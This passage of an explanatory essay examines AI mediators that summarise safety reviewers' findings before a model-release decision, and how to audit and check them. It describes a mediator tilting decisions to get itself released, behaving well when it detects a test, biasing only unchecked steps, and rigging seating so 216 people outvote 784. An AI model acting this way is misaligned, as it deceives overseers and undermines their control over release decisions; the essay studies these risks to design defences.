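Members may accept a plausible predicted ranking without thinking, so they should rank a few drafts themselves before they see it. They also can't check 64 drafts carefully. The mediator could show them only the comparisons that would change the winner, but then somebody has to verify that it picked the right ones. Members can also "correct" an accurate prediction to gain an advantage, just as they could misreport a preference in an ordinary vote. Finally, they can't correct predictions about drafts that the mediator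 never wrote.

### Accident, instruction or the model's own aim

The same tilt can have different causes, which call for different remedies. The model may have picked up an unintended habit in training, such as making every text more upbeat. An operator may have knowingly or unknowingly given it an instruction that favours one side. Or the model may have an aim of its own, such as getting itself released, and tilt the decision to achieve it.

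The studies described here provide evidence of accidental bias and of bias caused by instructions. None found a model steering a group for its own ends, but none was designed to look for this. A company should take the possibility seriously when the mediator is the model under review or a closely related one.

Removing the mediator's instructions helps to show whether the tilt comes from them or from training. If the tilt disappears, the instructions caused it, and the operator can rewrite them. If it persists, the cause is probably training, and the company needs to retrain the model or use another one.

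A swap test can help detect whether a mediator is trying to get itself released. The auditor gives the mediator the same nine reports twice, changing only whether they describe the mediator or a rival company's model. If it plays down the danger only when the reports describe itself, it should not mediate decisions about itself, whatever the reason. This difference would not prove that the mediator wanted to be released, because training on favourable descriptions of its maker's products could also produce it. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the mediator has no such aim, since a mediator with that aim would have a reason to behave well if it suspected a test.

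### If the mediator can recognise a test

Models already respond to clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models from five developers American survey questions and changed only how the person asking described themselves. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans, on the 500 questions that divided the parties most:

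| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models seem to have assumed a particular kind of questioner in the first row too, so it may not show their true position. When the researchers asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test, the models reported 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such reports may not reflect how the models reach their answers. The progressive description may also have had less effect because the answers were already close to the limit.

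The models were probably producing answers to please the person asking rather than to hide an aim, but either would make an audit misleading. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying who appears to be asking. An auditor could repeat a test of a mediator with instructions that seem to come from an eager product manager, a sceptical safety team or nobody in particular.

Tests that use invented or altered material, such as swapped sides, added or removed reports, or changed instructions, are the most likely to mislead, because the mediator may behave differently when a case looks staged. A tilt found in such a test is still real evidence, but finding no tilt is weak evidence if the model can distinguish the test from a real case. Running several models helps only if at least one of them doesn't detect the test.

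Checks on real decisions are more reliable. If an auditor picks finished cases at random and traces the reports to the summary and back, the mediator cannot predict which ones the auditor will pick, so it would have to behave well in all of them to be safe from detection. Members who correct their predicted votes are also checking a real decision. Comparing mediated groups with groups that had no mediator works too if the meetings are real, because it measures what the mediator does in ordinary use.

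A mediator could still tilt a decision only in the places auditors don't check. If they trace only quotations, for example, it could tilt the choice of drafts. Logging every draft, including rejected ones, gives auditors more to examine. If an AI does the tracing, it should not be a copy of the mediator, because a copy might share the mediator's habits or aims. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar precaution when they did not let the model that reconstructed the speeches write any of the summaries.

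## What AI mediators can and cannot do for scalable oversight

A mediator could pass every test for bias and still be no use to overseers, because a fair summary doesn't necessarily help anyone judge a model better. Who oversees the mediator is a separate question, and Tessler and colleagues point out that it is itself a scalable oversight problem.

### Whether AI help makes people better overseers

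The closest evidence on the first question concerns individuals, not groups. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on subjects such as contract law and medicine. Participants answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

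Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model scored 75% on its own, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This brought no significant benefit overall, but these participants did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, but if it holds up, it matters more to overseers than the overall score, because their job is to notice the rare cases in which the model is wrong. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers by searching online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

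An earlier experiment suggested that people and models do better together than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had information the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Review panels may keep more of this advantage than people answering exam questions. For example, if nobody has tested the monitoring system on overnight jobs, even a very capable model can't take that into account unless somebody provides the information. A mediator therefore seems most likely to help by collecting what reviewers know, although the experiments with hidden profiles show that this works only some of the time.

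### Critiques and debate

Tessler and colleagues suggest two ways to address the second question, both from research on scalable oversight. One is to have another model help people check the mediator by reading the thousand opinions and the group statement, then writing critiques of the statement. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that AI-written critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries.

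A critique can replace an impractically long check with a short one. Suppose the statement is that reviewers found the monitoring adequate, and the critic replies that report 412 describes a gap in the tests of overnight jobs. Anyone can check the critic's claim by reading 400 words, which takes under two minutes, instead of all thousand reports.

This works only for errors that the critic finds. If the critic reports no errors, the reader still doesn't know whether the statement is complete. A critic can also mislead by leaving something out. For example, report 633 might also describe a later test that closed the gap, which the critic didn't mention.

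Debate is meant to address misleading critiques. One model attacks the statement, another defends it, and a person decides which is right. Here the defender would point to report 633, and the person would have two reports to read. According to Tessler and colleagues, the evidence that debate works better than a single critique is promising but unsettled. The opposing arguments in the study by Recchia and colleagues amounted to a debate with one turn on each side, so the better results on the model's mistakes are mildly encouraging here too. But a debate can reveal only what at least one debater has noticed. If both debaters are copies of the mediator, all three may have overlooked the same report.

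### Layers of small groups

The other remedy is to split the job into parts small enough for a person to check. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator writes a statement for each table, then looks for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters.

| Layer | Statements written | What goes into each |
|---|---|---|
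| Tables | 100 | 10 people's opinions |
| Clusters | 10 | 10 table statements |
| Whole group | 1 | 10 cluster statements |

If testers submit 400-word reports, a member of a table can compare the table's statement with all ten reports in 16 minutes. At the higher layers, members compare ten statements instead, which takes about five minutes if each is 126 words, the average length in the Habermas Machine experiments. Together, the members can check all 111 statements without anyone having to read more than this.

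An early version of the idea dates from 2021, when Wu and colleagues used GPT-3 to summarise whole books although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a thousand reports at once, so layers are now needed mainly because people can't. Tessler and colleagues have not tested the design and say it needs testing in real settings.

A likely weakness is that each layer can lose information. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries represent minority opinions less well, and in this design the later summaries draw only on earlier summaries. Suppose three of the thousand testers each hold one of three findings that together show the danger of overnight jobs. The chance that random seating puts them at one table is about one in 14,000. In 72% of seatings they are in three different clusters, so the findings can be combined only in the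 last step, and only if each one is kept in both a table statement and a cluster statement. If each statement has an 80% chance of keeping a finding that only one person made, all three reach the last step with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%.

A company could avoid much of this loss by having each table forward the most important finding that only one member made, in that member's own words. At 30 words per table, the whole panel would produce 3,000 words, which take 12 minutes to read.

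### How 216 people could outvote 784

Layers can also let a minority decide the result. Suppose every group adopts the view that at least six of its ten members hold. Six people can then decide a table's view, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final result, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people can prevail even if the other 784 disagree. For this to happen, the 216 must sit six to a table at the right 36 tables. Politicians who draw electoral districts can exploit the same arithmetic.

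Random seating makes this practically impossible. There are 210 ways to choose six things out of ten. A winning arrangement requires 43 such choices: one to pick the clusters, six to pick the tables within them, and 36 to pick the seats. The chance of one is therefore

210⁴³ / (number of ways to choose 216 seats from 1,000) ≈ 1 in 10¹²⁵

With random seating, the 216 would on average carry about one table of the 36 they need.

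But the participants have to know that the seating was random. A mediator that assigned seats after reading everyone's opinions could work out a winning arrangement in seconds. Critiques of the statements wouldn't expose it, because each statement would accurately report what most of its table thought. The organiser should assign seats before anyone writes an opinion. It could publish the list of participants and the seating program, then run the program once with numbers from a public lottery drawn later, so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

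The rule in this example is harsher on minorities than the Habermas Machine, which gave them slightly more than their proportional weight after critiques. Even with honest seating, a view held by 100 people in 1,000 would almost certainly not prevail at any table under this rule, so the final result would leave out the view of a tenth of the panel. Tables should therefore report minority views as well as majority views.

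### Delegates for people who are absent

All these checks take members' time. Some researchers propose having an AI delegate take part when a person can't or won't, which raises the question of what makes a delegate faithful.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define faithfulness by results. A delegate need not use the words that its person would have used. It has to lead the procedure to an outcome that is worth as much, on average, to the participants:

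expected value of the outcome with the delegate = expected value of the outcome with the person

Researchers trained AI delegates on records of the Habermas Machine experiments and tested them on 330 discussions among 462 people who were not in the training data. The participants wrote their own opinions, and the delegates used these to write only the critiques of the first group statement. When trained delegates replaced one or all of the participants' critiques, the revised statements were worth about as much to the participants as those based on their own critiques. With untrained delegates, the revised statements were worth significantly less.

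The participants never judged these statements themselves. Instead, a reward model estimated how much each person would have agreed with them. The definition also allows a delegate to count as faithful when it leaves out everything a person had to say, if the mediator would have ignored that person anyway. In one comparison, replacing a single person's critique made little difference even when the delegate was poor, and Jarrett and colleagues suggest that this is because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. The critique from the reviewer who alone knows about the gap in monitoring would be one of these outliers.

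A delegate can lose a participant's objection. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The smaller trained delegate only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, while the larger one kept the warning. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the delegates for simulations and do not advocate using them in place of accountable people.

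*Habermolt* describes a public platform of the same name, where delegates worked for real users in 2026. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes in a document called its memory. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. In each discussion it joins, it writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements, and may add a statement of its own. The platform then uses the Schulze rule to pick a winning statement. By May the platform had 159 delegates, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

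The delegates' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means nearly identical text, opinions written from memory averaged 0.745 within a discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Where the model lacked information about a user, it may have filled the gap with its own usual answer.

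Users can correct the memory, the opinions, the rankings and the statements. Any change triggers a recount, and a weekly email points each user to the action most likely to misrepresent them. But only eight of 91 users whose delegates had submitted opinions through the platform ever revised an opinion. Correcting the memory affects only future discussions, so users have to find and fix old opinions one by one.

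Letting delegates argue with one another may make matters worse. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that groups of AI agents usually reached a consensus, but the consensus depended much more on the topic and the models' own biases than on the agents' initial opinions. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested groups of agents on moral questions that a single model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of these questions wrong because facts dropped out during discussion.

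For a review panel, this makes delegates a poor way to judge evidence. A delegate can't report a test that its person ran after the last interview. It could reasonably represent an absent person's preference between two rules if it has first interviewed them about those rules and the result shows people's votes and delegates' votes separately.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives a formula for estimating an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when each specialist says only whether the option in their own field is right.

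The formula could help a company check a mediator. Suppose the mediator sends each tester's report to one of four teams: hacking, biology, monitoring or launch plans. The company picks some reports at random. For each one it also picks a team at random and asks only whether the report belongs to that team. Usually the answer is no. Among those cases, let q be the share in which the mediator had not chosen the team that said no. With K possible answers,

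accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If q is 0.9 and K is 4, the mediator's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. When the mediator chooses a wrong team, there is a one in three chance that the company asked that same team, so a mediator that is wrong 30% of the time will conflict with the team's answer 10% of the time.

Narrow answers carry less information, so the company needs more of them. To be as precise as n complete answers, it needs

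n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

That is 3.9 times as many in this example. It would be 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and a system that is right only 20% of the time.

In a test on summaries of medical papers, the formula estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% that came from complete answers. The researchers generated the narrow answers from the known correct ones instead of asking real specialists, who may disagree about where their fields end. The method also measures average accuracy over many questions without showing which answers are wrong, and it needs questions with one right answer. A company could use it to measure how well its mediator sorts reports, but not to decide whether to release the model.

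### Making at least two people responsible

Somebody also needs the power to stop a bad decision. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies how to divide that power. They call an agent (a person or an AI) responsible for a harm if at some point it could have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. A procedure provides k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

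A simultaneous majority vote can fail this test completely. If nine reviewers vote 9–0 for a disastrous release, no single reviewer could have stopped it by voting differently, so by this definition nobody is responsible. Most people would still blame all nine, as Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge about a similar case, and other definitions of responsibility reflect that judgement. If instead the release needs approval from the head of security and then the chief scientist, either could have stopped it, so both are responsible and the procedure provides 2-oversight.

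Responsibility can also be shared without vetoes. In one of their examples, six factories take turns to dump waste into three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if all four factories that can reach it dump waste there. One agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three. Either agent can save all the fish by spreading its waste evenly over the lakes, so if any fish die, both agents are responsible.

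Mohsen and Naumov's main theorem is that if some division of control provides k-oversight, then a division among only k agents does too. They also give an algorithm that checks whether such a division exists and constructs it, in time polynomial in the size of the procedure. A company that wants two people answerable for every bad release therefore needs only two people with the right powers. Having two answerable people also protects the company against one rogue approver.

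The theorem is about power, but the nine reviewers lack knowledge, so they could still approve the release under 9-oversight. A mediator can create the same weakness in a panel that looks well protected. If every approver relies on one summary and it omits the danger, none of them will know to use their veto.

### Why a related mediator weakens oversight

This dependence on one summary is especially worrying when the mediator is the model under review or a close relative. The argument has four premises:

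1. Models with similar training make many of the same mistakes.
2. Where the mediator makes the same mistake as the overseen model, it passes the mistake on instead of catching it.
3. The mediator may also favour the overseen model, because it prefers that model's output or has a stake in the result.
4. Overseers who see only the mediator's output can't correct for either problem.

If these are true, people who use a related mediator will miss more of the model's faults than people who use an independent one.

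The evidence for the first premise is strong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a developer or a basic design made models' errors more similar.

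They also show how the second premise works. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

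A simple calculation shows what this can cost. Suppose the overseen model misreads 10% of the monitoring logs, and the mediator that checks its work also misreads 10%. If their errors are independent, both misread the same log 1% of the time. If the errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With ρ = 0.56 that is 6%, so six times as many errors get past both.

The figure of 0.56 is real, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it among models from different developers (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) when they judged which of two responses was better. In a larger comparison, leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. So a mediator related to the overseen model does share its errors, but an unrelated mediator of similar ability may share almost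 as many.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. The number of independent judges to which n correlated judges are equivalent is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, their answer differed from the majority of 100 people 9.1% of the time. The paper counts these cases as errors, but some may be defensible readings. Panels of human annotators were about twice as independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

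The third premise is less certain. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models can recognise their own output and prefer it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early studies often failed to separate this preference from quality, since a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. Later results conflict:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found a preference when judges marked against fixed criteria, and it was stronger when a judge recognised its own work.
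- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant preference after allowing for quality and for how strict each judge was. But labels that told a judge whether a text was its own did bias its scores.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models like text written by AI in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

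Models do seem to favor their own output in some settings, but the effect is easy to overstate. The results about labels suggest an easy precaution, removing the overseen model's name from the reports before the mediator reads them. A general preference for AI text would cause a different problem, because the mediator might give more space to reviewers who had polished their reports with AI. There is still no evidence of a mediator acting on a stake in the result, so that part of the premise is assumed out of caution.

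The fourth premise depends on the procedure, so it is the one that a company can most easily make false.

### A different model, the raw votes and a way round

If the mediator and the overseen model come from different developers, there is much less reason to worry that the mediator has a stake in the result or favours its maker's products. Evidence about correlated errors suggests that this does much less to stop the mediator from overlooking the same things as the overseen model.

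Mixing strong and weak models does more to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. The small models were about 66% accurate, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so they would make poor mediators on their own. One could still list findings missing from the main summary, since people can quickly dismiss its false alarms. A company can also run such a model on its own machines, without sending confidential safety reports to a competitor. Better open-weight models may lose some of the advantage of making different errors, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that errors become more alike as models improve.

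Another option is to limit what the mediator sees. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where several AI jurors judge a piece of reasoning, the moderator reads the jurors' discussion but not the reasoning. A moderator that read the reasoning could form an opinion and suppress dissent by never letting the dissenter speak. A review panel could likewise withhold the evidence from an AI that only manages turns and time. An AI that summarises evidence has to read it, so the company should use separate systems for moderating and summarising.

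Keeping the raw votes means storing the original reports, the ballots people actually cast, the seating and every draft. If somebody later doubts the mediator, the company can count the ballots under another rule or have another model summarise the same reports. This isn't possible if the mediator only predicted the ballots, so people should cast real votes on at least the final options.

The last safeguard is a right to bypass the mediator by sending a short, unedited message to everyone who will decide. Any member could use it, so the overnight-jobs finding could reach the approvers even if every summary had dropped it. A word limit keeps the volume manageable. If one in 20 of a thousand testers sent 50 words, the approvers would have 2,500 words to read, which would take about ten minutes. An employee who wants the launch to go ahead could get colleagues to flood the channel, but the approvers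 would see the flood and the name on each message.

A right may have little effect if people must remember to use it, as the eight Habermolt users out of 91 suggest. The company should prompt people instead. Before the vote, it could show each tester the final summary and ask whether it contains their most important finding. If a tester answers no, the company would send that tester's own words to the approvers along with the summary.
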